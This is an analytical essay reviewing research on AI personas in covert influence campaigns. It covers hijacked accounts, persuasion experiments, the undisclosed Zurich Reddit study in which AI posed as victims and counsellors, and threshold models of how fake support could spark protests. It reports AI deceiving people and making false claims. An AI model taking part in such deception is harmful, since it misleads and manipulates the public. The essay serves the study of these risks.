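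The operators were also hard to remove. Elmas (2023) counted 29,000 fake trends and 212,000 accounts between 2015 and 2022 in a follow-up study, *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*. Twitter purged accounts en masse at least six times from June 2018 onwards. Each time the operators soon brought in replacements, including accounts created years before, and the practice was still going on in 2023.

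### The 2020 takedown

In June 2020 Twitter removed 7,340 accounts that it attributed to the youth wing of Turkey's ruling party, the AKP. Grossman, Akis and colleagues (2020) examined the network in *Political Retweet Rings and Compromised Accounts*. It had posted about 37 million tweets and combined invented personas, groups of accounts that systematically shared one another's posts, and hijacked accounts that praised President Erdoğan. The average tweet received only 3.7 likes, replies and shares in total.

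Some of the removed accounts belonged to the government's critics. One had links to ByLock, a messaging app whose users the government treats as members of the movement it blames for the 2016 coup attempt. Another appeared to belong to a genuine human rights group. Grossman and colleagues found no suspicious tweets from either account and no evidence that the organisations had taken part. Twitter explained that the network had repeatedly targeted them. The takedown removed both critics' accounts along with the propaganda, whether or not the hackers intended this.

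The hijacked accounts also complicate the attribution. Elmas and colleagues found that 77 accounts from the takedown had promoted fake trends. Only five of these seemed to support the government, while eight openly opposed it and 25 only promoted demands for policy reforms. Grossman and colleagues had already doubted whether the party directed the posts about reform. The party's supporters and other customers may have used the same commercial service. If so, the attribution to the youth wing could be right for the network as a whole but wrong for many of its accounts.

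### Bought accounts and willing supporters

An operator who buys an account gets its age and sometimes its followers, and no owner is likely to demand it back. But the seller's identity may not suit the campaign, and followers may notice when an account that used to post about football starts posting about Ukraine. Investigators often can't tell a bought account from a stolen one. Elmas and colleagues found a group of about 2,000 accounts, most of them created between 2012 and 2014, that joined the attacks only in January 2019. They suspected that the operators had bought or hijacked the accounts in bulk, or done both.

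In cyborg propaganda, account owners don't object to the AI-written posts because they have agreed to publish them. Kunst and colleagues describe this as a case where "identity is authentic, while articulation is synthetic." They imagine an app that warns its users that the campaign is losing the argument over a tax bill and tells them to post at once.

It is unclear how widely campaigns do this. One company, Greenfly, advertises that it can "synchronize an army of advocates to amplify your message", but Kunst and colleagues treat such marketing as evidence of what companies say their products can do, not of how customers have used them.

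For an operator, the main limit on cyborg propaganda is that it needs real supporters to post the AI-written text, and they can refuse or show a journalist the instructions. Hijacking needs no supporters, which makes it more attractive to a foreign state or an unpopular faction. Posts from hijacked accounts are also a worse guide to public opinion than posts from willing supporters, because the accounts' owners may oppose the cause.

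### Hijacked accounts and uprisings

The Bluesky campaign tried to weaken support for Ukraine, and the Turkish operators mostly sold publicity. None of these cases shows hijacked accounts starting an uprising. The researchers counted accounts, trends and engagement, which don't show whether anybody joined a protest.

A hijacked account might be useful in an uprising because somebody deciding whether to join a march may ignore a stranger's post but take notice when a colleague or a trusted local journalist appears to be going. The deception is also easy to expose, because friends can phone the account's owner and ask. A false call to protest might still bring people out if the owner took a day to notice it, or if an internet shutdown kept the owner from denying it.

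After mass protests against Turkey's government in the summer of 2013, the AKP recruited 6,000 people to shape opinion on social media and counter its critics. Grossman and colleagues write that this group later harassed journalists, politicians and other critics and broke into their accounts.

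## Can AI personas change what people believe?

An AI persona can influence a reader in two ways. It can argue, for example that the government is corrupt or that a fuel tax is unfair. It can also make an opinion look more common than it is by being one of many accounts posting the same view. Researchers have studied the effect of arguments much more than the effect of how popular an opinion appears.

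Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Volunteers, usually paid, rate how strongly they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then chat with an AI model that argues for the statement, while a control group has a neutral chat or none. Everyone rates the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups. An effect of 10 points means people moved 10 points on average, not that one person in ten changed sides.

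### Persuasion by argument

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest test so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. The strongest commercial models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points. A 200-word message written by AI, with no conversation, moved them by about 7.

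Models were more persuasive when instructed to focus on facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to moral values. The more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded, but many of the claims were wrong. One version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The falsehoods didn't seem to help, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that argued from facts.

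In these experiments, giving a model personal information about the participant increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. This suggests that psychological profiles like those GoLaxy planned would do little to improve a persona's arguments, though they might still help an operator choose whom to approach. The researchers also raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, by having a second model pick the most promising of several draft replies. They had trained the second model on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how much people's views changed. Few operators have such data, so the method is less accessible than the size of the Llama model suggests.

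Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring messages to the reader, and none from conversation. In the UK experiments, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, but that advantage amounts to only three or four points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

Opinions about well-known candidates seem harder to move. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and they moved two to three points towards its candidate. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though bigger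 than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

The Canadian figure looks more dramatic because it measures the gap between two opposing campaigns. People who had talked to a model supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who had talked to a model supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. Among those who talked to the pro-Carney model, his support rose by 5 points.

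The comparison with advertising is less settled than Rand's remark suggests. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, but that estimate comes from other studies in other conditions. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots and advertisements directly in an experiment with 5,267 people, and found that a conversation with Claude was no more persuasive than a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Models have improved since then, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which also compared AI with campaign advertisements, concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative to them.

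### People who don't know that they are talking to AI

Lin and colleagues told their American participants that they would be talking to a neutral AI, whereas a persona hides that it is an AI. This concealment seems to matter less than one might expect. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, chatbots argued for cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status, with some identifying themselves as AI and others claiming to be human. The two kinds were equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later.

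In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants talked with a person or an AI without being told which. The AI models were more persuasive than every group of people they faced, beating ordinary volunteers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions, had researched the issues in advance and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

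Much of the AI models' advantage came from speed. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

This limit applies to any persona that has to pass as a person, because an account that answered every comment with 300 words in under a second would soon look like a machine. A disguised persona would therefore lose the AI's advantage over the best human debaters, but it would still argue about as well as they do. The coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, and the Russian operation of 2016 could not have hired thousands of people who argue that well.

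### How long the effects last

| Experiment | Participants | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in three experiments | About 9 to 12 points for the strongest models | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect left after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, US experiment | More than 2,300 | 2 to 3 points | About a third left after a month or more |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5,198 | 0.36 on a five-point scale | 0.21 after five weeks |
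| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 2,782 who answered the follow-up | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The one-third figure for American voters is less certain than it looks. It comes from an analysis showing that people whose views had shifted more at first were still further from their original views a month later. When Lin and colleagues compared the groups directly, most of the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from zero, partly because fewer people had answered the second survey.

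In the 2026 study, which had the longest follow-up, most of the AI's effect had gone within ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But uprisings can move faster than that. Tunisia's president fled after four weeks of protest, and based on these figures, a third or more of an effect might last that long.

We also can't tell what people will do from a change in their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The conversations that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue, among the best ways to change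 their minds, was the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, which may explain the difference. Existing supporters matter more to someone trying to start a rebellion, although signing a petition in Britain is far safer than protesting under a repressive government.

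### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view. The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments under invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first guessed the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

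The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments, and that no user had said they suspected AI wrote them.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. None of the users had consented, the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and some people had discussed painful subjects with AI personas posing as victims or counsellors. Reddit's chief lawyer condemned the experiment as morally and legally wrong. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

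Ethics aside, the headline result is weak evidence. Users award deltas publicly and sometimes out of politeness, and nobody measured their opinions before the exchange or a month after it. The human rate came from the forum's ordinary commenters, many of whom may have put little effort into their replies, so it doesn't show how AI compares with people trying equally hard. Readers may also have been persuaded by a false identity, such as a trauma counsellor's apparent experience, rather than by the argument. Users of this forum have also asked others to change their minds, which is unusual on the internet. The team never published the full study, so other researchers can't check it.

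The experiment is better evidence for the first step, that AI accounts can pass as people. They did so for months in a forum full of attentive readers.

### Persuasion by apparent numbers

A single persona can persuade people only with arguments, but a swarm can also create a synthetic consensus, the false impression that most people agree. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after a group of actors had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. People went along with the group about a third of the time. Many of those who did privately knew that the group was wrong, so a false majority can change what people say without changing what they believe.

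Small signals of popularity also influence people outside the laboratory. In an experiment published in 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news website a single fake positive vote. Later readers followed it, and the comments ended up with ratings about 25% higher than comments without a fake vote. Fake negative votes had no such effect because other readers corrected them. But rating a comment highly is a much smaller step than changing one's political views.

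Experiments with several AI agents at once are still rare. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people into group chats with three agents. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two agreed. For a third group, two agents agreed at first, then joined the one that disagreed, one after the other. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed from the start. On questions of value, the differences between groups were smaller and less consistent.

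If this pattern holds for personas posing as people, a fake crowd might have little influence on value judgements, such as "the government is unjust". But a reader who sees many accounts repeating a factual claim, such as "the army has refused its orders", may well believe it.

The study can't establish that the number of opponents alone changed people's views, though. Three opponents can put forward more arguments than one, and in the larger experiments the number of claims predicted persuasion well. The clearest result was also about how far people's views moved in either direction. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the main difference between unanimous opposition and gradual switching narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

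Some participants moved the other way. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordination and held their original view more firmly. Some people were also suspicious when agents changed sides without explanation, while others took the growing agreement as a reason for confidence. A swarm that shows too much agreement could therefore strengthen the opinions it was meant to weaken.

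A related tactic is to let people watch someone else change their mind. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants found an AI persuader more convincing when they saw a second agent come to agree with it than when they saw the agent resist. Neither version differed significantly from the control condition, so the gap may be mainly due to resistance making the persuader seem less convincing. The experiment measured how persuasive the AI seemed, which, as Chen and colleagues warn, is rarely a good guide to whether it changes anyone's opinion.

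Personas might also change whom people listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), researchers added one bot to small networks of people who could choose whom to follow. About 70% of participants followed it at least once, and they also tended to follow other people whose views were close to the bot's. Some followed it even though they suspected it was artificial. The bot's views were accurate, and participants' beliefs became more accurate too. A bot that spread falsehoods might have attracted fewer followers, or lost them once people checked what it said.

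Adding AI to a network doesn't necessarily polarise people. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) compared all-human groups, all-AI groups, and groups with equal numbers of each. The mixed groups ended up least polarised. The researchers describe the results as preliminary. The AI participants also had the same task as the people, whereas a swarm would be working for one side.

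### Evidence from real campaigns

In the best study of a real covert campaign, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues examined the Internet Research Agency's Twitter posts from 2016. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users before and after the election and combined the responses with data on which posts could have appeared in those users' feeds.

One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and people who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. Most of the audience therefore needed little persuading to oppose Hillary Clinton. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians. The researchers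 found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The campaign may still have had some effect. The study covered only one platform, and a survey of this size could miss a small effect or one confined to a few people. It also measured what people thought and how they voted, not how many others they believed agreed with them. But the study found no sign that the campaign, with its large staff and years of work, changed the outcomes that most worried people at the time.

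The closest field evidence on AI is a study by Wack and colleagues of a Russia-linked propaganda site. After the site adopted generative AI, it published more articles on a broader range of subjects, but individual articles were about as persuasive as before. The researchers measured persuasiveness by showing the articles to survey participants, so the study doesn't show whether the site's visitors changed their minds or how many read more than a headline.

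### From a conversation to a feed

Attention is probably the largest of several likely reasons for the gap between the experiments and the 2016 campaign. Researchers in the 2026 debating study paid participants, who spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, whereas a social media user can scroll past a persona in a second. Chen and colleagues therefore separate receiving a message from accepting it, and argue that most studies of AI measure only acceptance. They estimated that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. But conventional campaigns were much easier to expand, because it is easier to buy an audience for a video than to get a million strangers to chat with a bot.

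If personas hold a proper conversation with 2% of the people in a city of one million and shift their opinions by 10 points on average, average opinion in the city moves by 0.2 points. If the effect fades as it did in the 2026 study, only about 0.03 points remain several months later.

Short posts reach more people but influence each of them less. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three comments from their peers on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football or weight-loss drugs. Their opinions changed little overall, shifting slightly towards more balanced positions. The study mainly found that language models are poor at imitating such changes, which is another reason for caution about Orlando's simulated campaign.

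Repeated contact could make a swarm more persuasive. Most experiments involve a single conversation, but a persona can stay in someone's feed for months. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can shift opinions and voting preferences by increasing amounts. The study simulated search results, a Twitter feed and a voice assistant, so participants had fewer distractions than in real life. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations with an AI add up or only replace earlier effects that have faded.

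Distrust does not reliably protect people from persuasion. In experiments, labeling a message as AI-written has not reduced its effect, and participants in the 2026 study could barely tell which partners were giving them false information. People seem to resist more when they suspect that several voices are working together. If so, telling readers that accounts are coordinated might protect them better than telling them that AI wrote the posts.

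The experiments also leave out opposing arguments. A participant hears one advocate for several minutes, then gives an opinion before anyone else can reply. In a real dispute, the government, its opponents, journalists and friends all respond, and each side may have its own AI. The models supporting Harris and Trump moved people in opposite directions, so two equally matched campaigns might cancel out much of each other's effect. The campaigns would not be equally matched under a government that controls the press and blocks websites. State media could drown out the personas, or people who distrust state media might have no credible source to correct what the personas tell them.

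DiResta's doubts about the effect on public opinion therefore fit the field evidence well. No real campaign has shown anything close to a 10-point shift, and making content cheaper doesn't get people to read it. There is still reason for concern, because skilled persuasion has become cheaper, AI can hold far more conversations than a human staff, and the petition experiments suggest that it can get people who already agree to act. A campaign that left average opinion unchanged could still matter if it reached a few thousand opponents of the government at the right moment.

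None of these experiments tested whether a crowd of personas posing as ordinary citizens can change what such opponents believe about one another when the opponents don't know the crowd is fake.

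## Can faked support bring people onto the streets?

A faked uprising is most likely to recruit people who already hate the government but think that few others do. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that swarms could "tip latent norms into action", turning a widely held private view into open protest. Whether this could work depends on why people stay at home and what they do when they hear that others are going to protest.

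### Why opponents of a government stay at home

One reason is risk. The police can easily arrest ten protesters, but not 100,000, so each person is safer in a larger crowd.

Another reason to stay home is free-riding. If the government falls, everyone who disliked it benefits, including those who never marched. One more marcher rarely decides the result, so people are tempted to let others take the risk. A large crowd makes joining safer but also makes each person's presence less necessary, so expecting one can either encourage people to march or discourage them.

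The third reason is preference falsification, which means hiding one's real political views for fear of the consequences. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. If most people pretend to support the government, each of them sees mostly supporters and keeps pretending. A government that nearly everyone detests can therefore look secure.

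In Kuran's model, each person sides publicly with either the government or the opposition. Let x be the person's private view, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let S be the share of public support that the person expects the opposition to have. The person sides with the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F(S) is the benefit of being known as an opponent of the government, such as company and mutual support, and it grows as the opposition grows. f(1 − S) is the same benefit for the government's supporters. N is the satisfaction of taking a public position close to one's real view. The formula leaves out the value of a new government because one person's choice has almost no effect on whether the government changes.

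When S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with milder objections to the government begin to change sides. Each change raises S again. Kuran concludes that a government's support can crumble after "a slight surge in the opposition's apparent size". Because S is only an estimate, fake accounts could raise it without changing anyone's private view.

Kuran's main example is the Iranian revolution of 1978–79. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left the country, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. These misjudgments fit the theory but don't prove it, because observers would have been equally surprised if Iranians had sincerely supported the Shah and then changed their minds within a year. Nobody has a reliable measure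 of what Iranians privately thought beforehand.

### Leipzig in 1989

East Germany is a better-documented case. In June 1953, half a million people revolted, and the regime put the revolt down by force. The country then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years. On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party). *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations from 25 September, peaking at more than 300,000 people on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell three days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

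Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* treats 42 Monday demonstrations in East Germany between 1989 and 1991 as a cascade of information. Each East German knew something about how bad the regime was, from experience at work or with the police, but didn't know how typical that experience was. A march revealed some of this knowledge, because people with little to complain about would not have taken the risk. Those who had stayed at home then thought worse of the regime, and some joined the next march. A crowd had the most effect when it was larger than expected and included moderates, since everyone expected committed activists to turn out anyway. The marches slowly died out once they had little left to reveal.

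In Kuran's model, citizens learn how many others oppose the government, while in Lohmann's they also learn how bad the government is. A fake crowd could mislead them in either model, but Lohmann's gives them a stronger reason to doubt it. The Leipzig marches were informative because marching was dangerous. Posting online involves almost no effort or risk, so a reader who suspects that many accounts are fake has little reason to change their opinion because of a post.

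Researchers disagree about why the protesters took part. In late 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 residents of Leipzig, many of whom said they had believed their participation would make a difference. Opp concluded that the protesters had overestimated their chance of success. Lohmann replied that people who knew the revolution had succeeded might have misremembered their expectations, and that their belief might have been accurate anyway.

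Lohmann used an imagined example to show that people can rebel without overestimating their influence. Ten citizens can overthrow a regime if at least three of them revolt. A new regime is worth 1 to each of them, whether or not they take part. Each also faces a private loss from protesting, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and protests if that loss is smaller than the chance that their participation will decide the outcome.

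The example has three equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which everybody's expectations turn out to be right. In the first, nobody protests. In the second, each citizen has about a 3.6% chance of protesting, and the revolt has roughly a 0.5% chance of success. In the third, each has about a 28% chance of protesting, and the revolt succeeds about 57% of the time. The citizens and their grievances are the same in all three, so the revolt's chances differ only because citizens expect different things of one another.

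That makes expectations look like a good target for a fake campaign, but in this example, raising them too far could keep people at home. A citizen who feels sure that three others will protest has no reason to go, because joining them would not affect the result.

### A cascade with one fake participant

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a simple account of how a protest grows. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others they must see taking part before they join. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

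If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks the window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. Granovetter joked that a newspaper would blame the first event on "a crowd of radicals" and the second on a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although the crowds differ in only one person's threshold. The size of a protest is therefore a poor guide to how angry people are.

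If F(x) is the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) is the share taking part at time t, then the share taking part a moment later is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The riot stops growing when r(t + 1) equals r(t).

Suppose people in the second crowd, which stalled, also mistake one fake participant for a real one. The two people with a threshold of 2 count the window-breaker and the fake, so both join. That makes three real rioters, enough to bring in the person with a threshold of 3 even if the fake is exposed at that moment, and the riot again grows to 100.

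If people suspect the fake and count it as half a person, they count only one and a half participants, and the riot stops at one real person. If there are f fakes in a crowd of n people, and each fake is given a weight w between 0 and 1, the formula becomes r(t + 1) = F[r(t) + wf/n].

| Thresholds in the crowd | What people believe | Real people who join |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 ... 99 | No fakes | 100 |
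| 0, 2, 2, 3 ... 99 | No fakes | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 ... 99 | One fake, counted in full | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 ... 99 | One fake, counted as half | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 ... 99 | Two fakes, each counted as half | 100 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 ... 99 | No fakes, but every participant counted as half | 1 |

Doubt about fakes doesn't necessarily protect a crowd, because an operator who can add accounts cheaply can use more of them to offset the lower weight people give each one. The last row shows a worse outcome for genuine protesters. If people can't tell which participants are real, they may discount all of them, and a protest that everyone would have joined stops after one person breaks a window.

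All this assumes that a fake persona can take part in a protest, but it can't physically attend. It can post that it is going, or that thousands have already arrived, but anyone who turns up can see how many people are there. The fake in the example had to be believed only until two real people had joined. Fakes are less likely to work when real turnout would fall well short of what people want to see. Suppose there is one protester in the square, and ten people at home will each join only if they see 20 others. Nineteen fakes could bring the ten out, but on arrival each would find only ten others and probably leave. Fakes can therefore start a protest that was already very close to starting, but they can't keep one going if too few real people turn up.

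Real crowds are also less fragile than Granovetter's. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, kept the thresholds but added a little randomness, so that someone might join slightly before their threshold was reached or hold back slightly after. The probability that a person takes part is 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already taking part and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. In simulations, this randomness largely removed the fragility.

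With m at 0.2, one of the values Macy and Evtushenko used, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one participant has a 45% chance of joining in the next round. One convincing fake would raise that to 50%. The riot no longer depends on any one person joining, so one fake makes much less difference. Macy and Evtushenko also found that chance behaviour can start a protest in a group that seemed to have too few instigators, especially if the group is large. A protest that followed a burst of fake posts might therefore have started without them.

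### What happens when citizens expect manipulation

People in Granovetter's model respond to how many others are taking part, without considering who might want them to believe that number. Economists study that problem with a coordination game, in which each citizen's best choice depends on what the others will choose.

Let θ be the strength of a regime. The regime falls if the share of citizens who attack it is at least θ. A regime with θ below 0 collapses without any attack, one with θ above 1 survives even if everyone attacks, and anything in between depends on turnout. Attacking costs c, which lies between 0 and 1, and taking part in a successful revolt is worth 1. Citizens can't observe θ. Citizen i sees only a noisy signal,

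xᵢ = θ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is a random error that differs from person to person, normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. A signal could be a rumour that soldiers have gone unpaid, or a neighbour's story about a local protest.

Citizens attack if their signal falls below some cut-off x*, so the share who attack is Φ((x* − θ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two conditions determine the outcome:

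- A regime at the borderline strength θ* faces an attack exactly large enough to topple it: θ* = Φ((x* − θ*)/σ).
- A citizen whose signal is exactly x* is undecided, so the chance that the regime falls equals the cost of attacking: Φ((θ* − x*)/σ) = c.

The two values of Φ add up to 1, which gives θ* = 1 − c. If the cost is 0.7, only regimes with a strength of 0.3 or less fall, although a united population could topple any regime up to a strength of 1. Regimes between those two strengths survive because their opponents aren't sure enough that others will join them.

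Edmond (2013), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, lets the regime bias these signals. The regime secretly adds an amount a, so citizens see θ + a + εᵢ and the regime looks stronger than it is. Larger biases take more resources. Citizens can't see a, but they know the regime has a reason to inflate the signals and take that into account.

Such citizens can't simply subtract the bias, because it depends on the regime's strength, which only the regime knows. A regime that is certain to fall doesn't waste money on propaganda, and a very strong one hardly needs it. Regimes just strong enough to survive have the most to gain, and they make themselves look stronger than they are. A citizen who sees signs of strength therefore can't tell whether they come from a strong regime or a weaker one. Edmond found that if each signal is precise enough, manipulation makes the regime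 harder to overthrow, because citizens rely heavily on precise signals and the bias shifts everybody's signal in the same direction.

Giving citizens more sources has the opposite effect. The regime must pay to bias each one, so it becomes easier to overthrow unless manipulation has strong economies of scale. Edmond was writing before language models, which could create such economies. If a government can run ten thousand personas for little more than the price of a hundred, extra sources may no longer protect its citizens.

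An opponent can instead manipulate the signals, subtracting an amount b from each so that the regime looks weaker. The effect depends on what citizens expect. The following figures are illustrative and use a cost of 0.7, a σ of 0.1 and a b of 0.1.

| Is there a campaign? | Do citizens expect one? | Strongest regime that falls |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.30 |
| Yes | No | 0.38 |
| Yes | Yes, and they guess its size correctly | 0.30 |
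| No | Yes | 0.22 |

A fake-account campaign that citizens don't suspect brings down some regimes that would otherwise have survived. Once citizens expect the campaign and correct for it, the advantage disappears. If the operator then stopped, citizens would go on correcting for a bias that no longer existed, and the regime would be safer than if nobody had ever interfered. For the same reason, a regime gains if people wrongly believe that fake accounts are exaggerating its weakness.

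In Edmond's model, the regime keeps an advantage over suspicious citizens because it knows its own strength and adjusts the bias to match. A foreign intelligence service or a hired firm usually doesn't know whether the army would fire on a crowd, so citizens can more easily discount its bias. A faction of generals might know, and could perhaps exploit the same confusion against the regime.

The game leaves out free-riding because only those who take part receive the reward for success. People are therefore always more willing to join when they expect a larger crowd, as in Granovetter's model.

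### Social media and protest in Russia

Some of the best evidence that online networks can increase protest comes from *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020), a study of VK, Russia's most popular social network. Protests broke out in Russia in December 2011 after fraud in the parliamentary elections. The study covers 625 cities, 133 of which had a protest on the first weekend after the vote.

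Comparing cities with many and few VK users would prove little, because a young, educated city might have both more users and more protesters. The researchers needed a source of VK's popularity in some cities that was unrelated to politics, and they used the network's origins. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 among students at Saint Petersburg State University. Those students' friends and relatives at home joined early, which gave VK a lasting lead in the students' home cities. The number of students each city sent to the university in Durov's years, compared with the years just before and after, was largely a matter of chance.

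Using that variation, the researchers estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK's later popularity in a city did not predict protests there before the network existed, which suggests that the cities where it caught on weren't simply more rebellious. *Social media and protest participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023) reports that the results held after errors in two control variables were corrected.

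Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK mainly helped people who were already dissatisfied to coordinate. It does not seem to have turned people against the government. Cities with more users gave the ruling party and its candidates more votes, and their residents were less likely to say, weeks before the election, that they were ready to protest. Content on the network was on average neutral or favourable towards the government. For almost every city that had a protest, activists had set up a VK group where people could find out the time and place. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, even though news of the fraud circulated widely on both. The effect was also larger in big cities, where crowds are harder to organise.

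This partly supports the idea that a fake campaign could bring people onto the streets. A fake account can announce a time and place as well as a real one, and people who are already angry may need little else. But the network may also have worked through social pressure, since users could see that their friends were going, and a fake account can't easily replace a friend. The study's 19% figure is for a whole platform of real people, so it doesn't show what a few thousand fake personas would add. The researchers also warn that the 2011 protests took the government by surprise. A government that expects protests can censor calls to join them or flood the network with its own material.

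### Hong Kong students who expected a bigger crowd

A field experiment in Hong Kong tested the central assumption of the cascade argument, that people are more likely to protest when they expect a larger turnout. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, recruited university students before the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. The students said whether they planned to go and estimated how many others would, and were paid for accurate estimates. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen group the actual share of their fellow students who planned to go. They then collected new estimates and, after the march, asked who had gone.

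Students became less likely to go when they learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought, and more likely to go when they learned that it would be lower. For these students, other people's participation was a substitute for their own, consistent with the free-rider problem.

If this holds generally, fake support could backfire. Suppose nobody in Granovetter's first crowd goes if they expect more than 60 others, because they think they aren't needed. Without a fake campaign, the crowd grows to 61 people and stops. If a campaign convinces everyone in advance that 70 people are going, nobody goes, not even the person who would have gone alone.

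This result may not hold generally. The July march in 2016 was familiar and mostly peaceful, and students who joined ran little risk of being shot or imprisoned. Safety in numbers therefore mattered little, and free-riding had the stronger influence. Under a government that kills protesters, a larger crowd offers much more protection, so safety in numbers could easily outweigh free-riding. Researchers could not ethically run the same experiment there.

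Other studies suggest that the effect of apparent support depends on who the protesters are and how they are connected. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) reports two German field experiments that gave supporters of opposing movements either high or low estimates of turnout. Supporters of the left-leaning movement became more willing to go when they expected a larger protest on their own side, while supporters of the right-leaning movement became less willing. The researchers attribute the difference to stronger social motives on the left.

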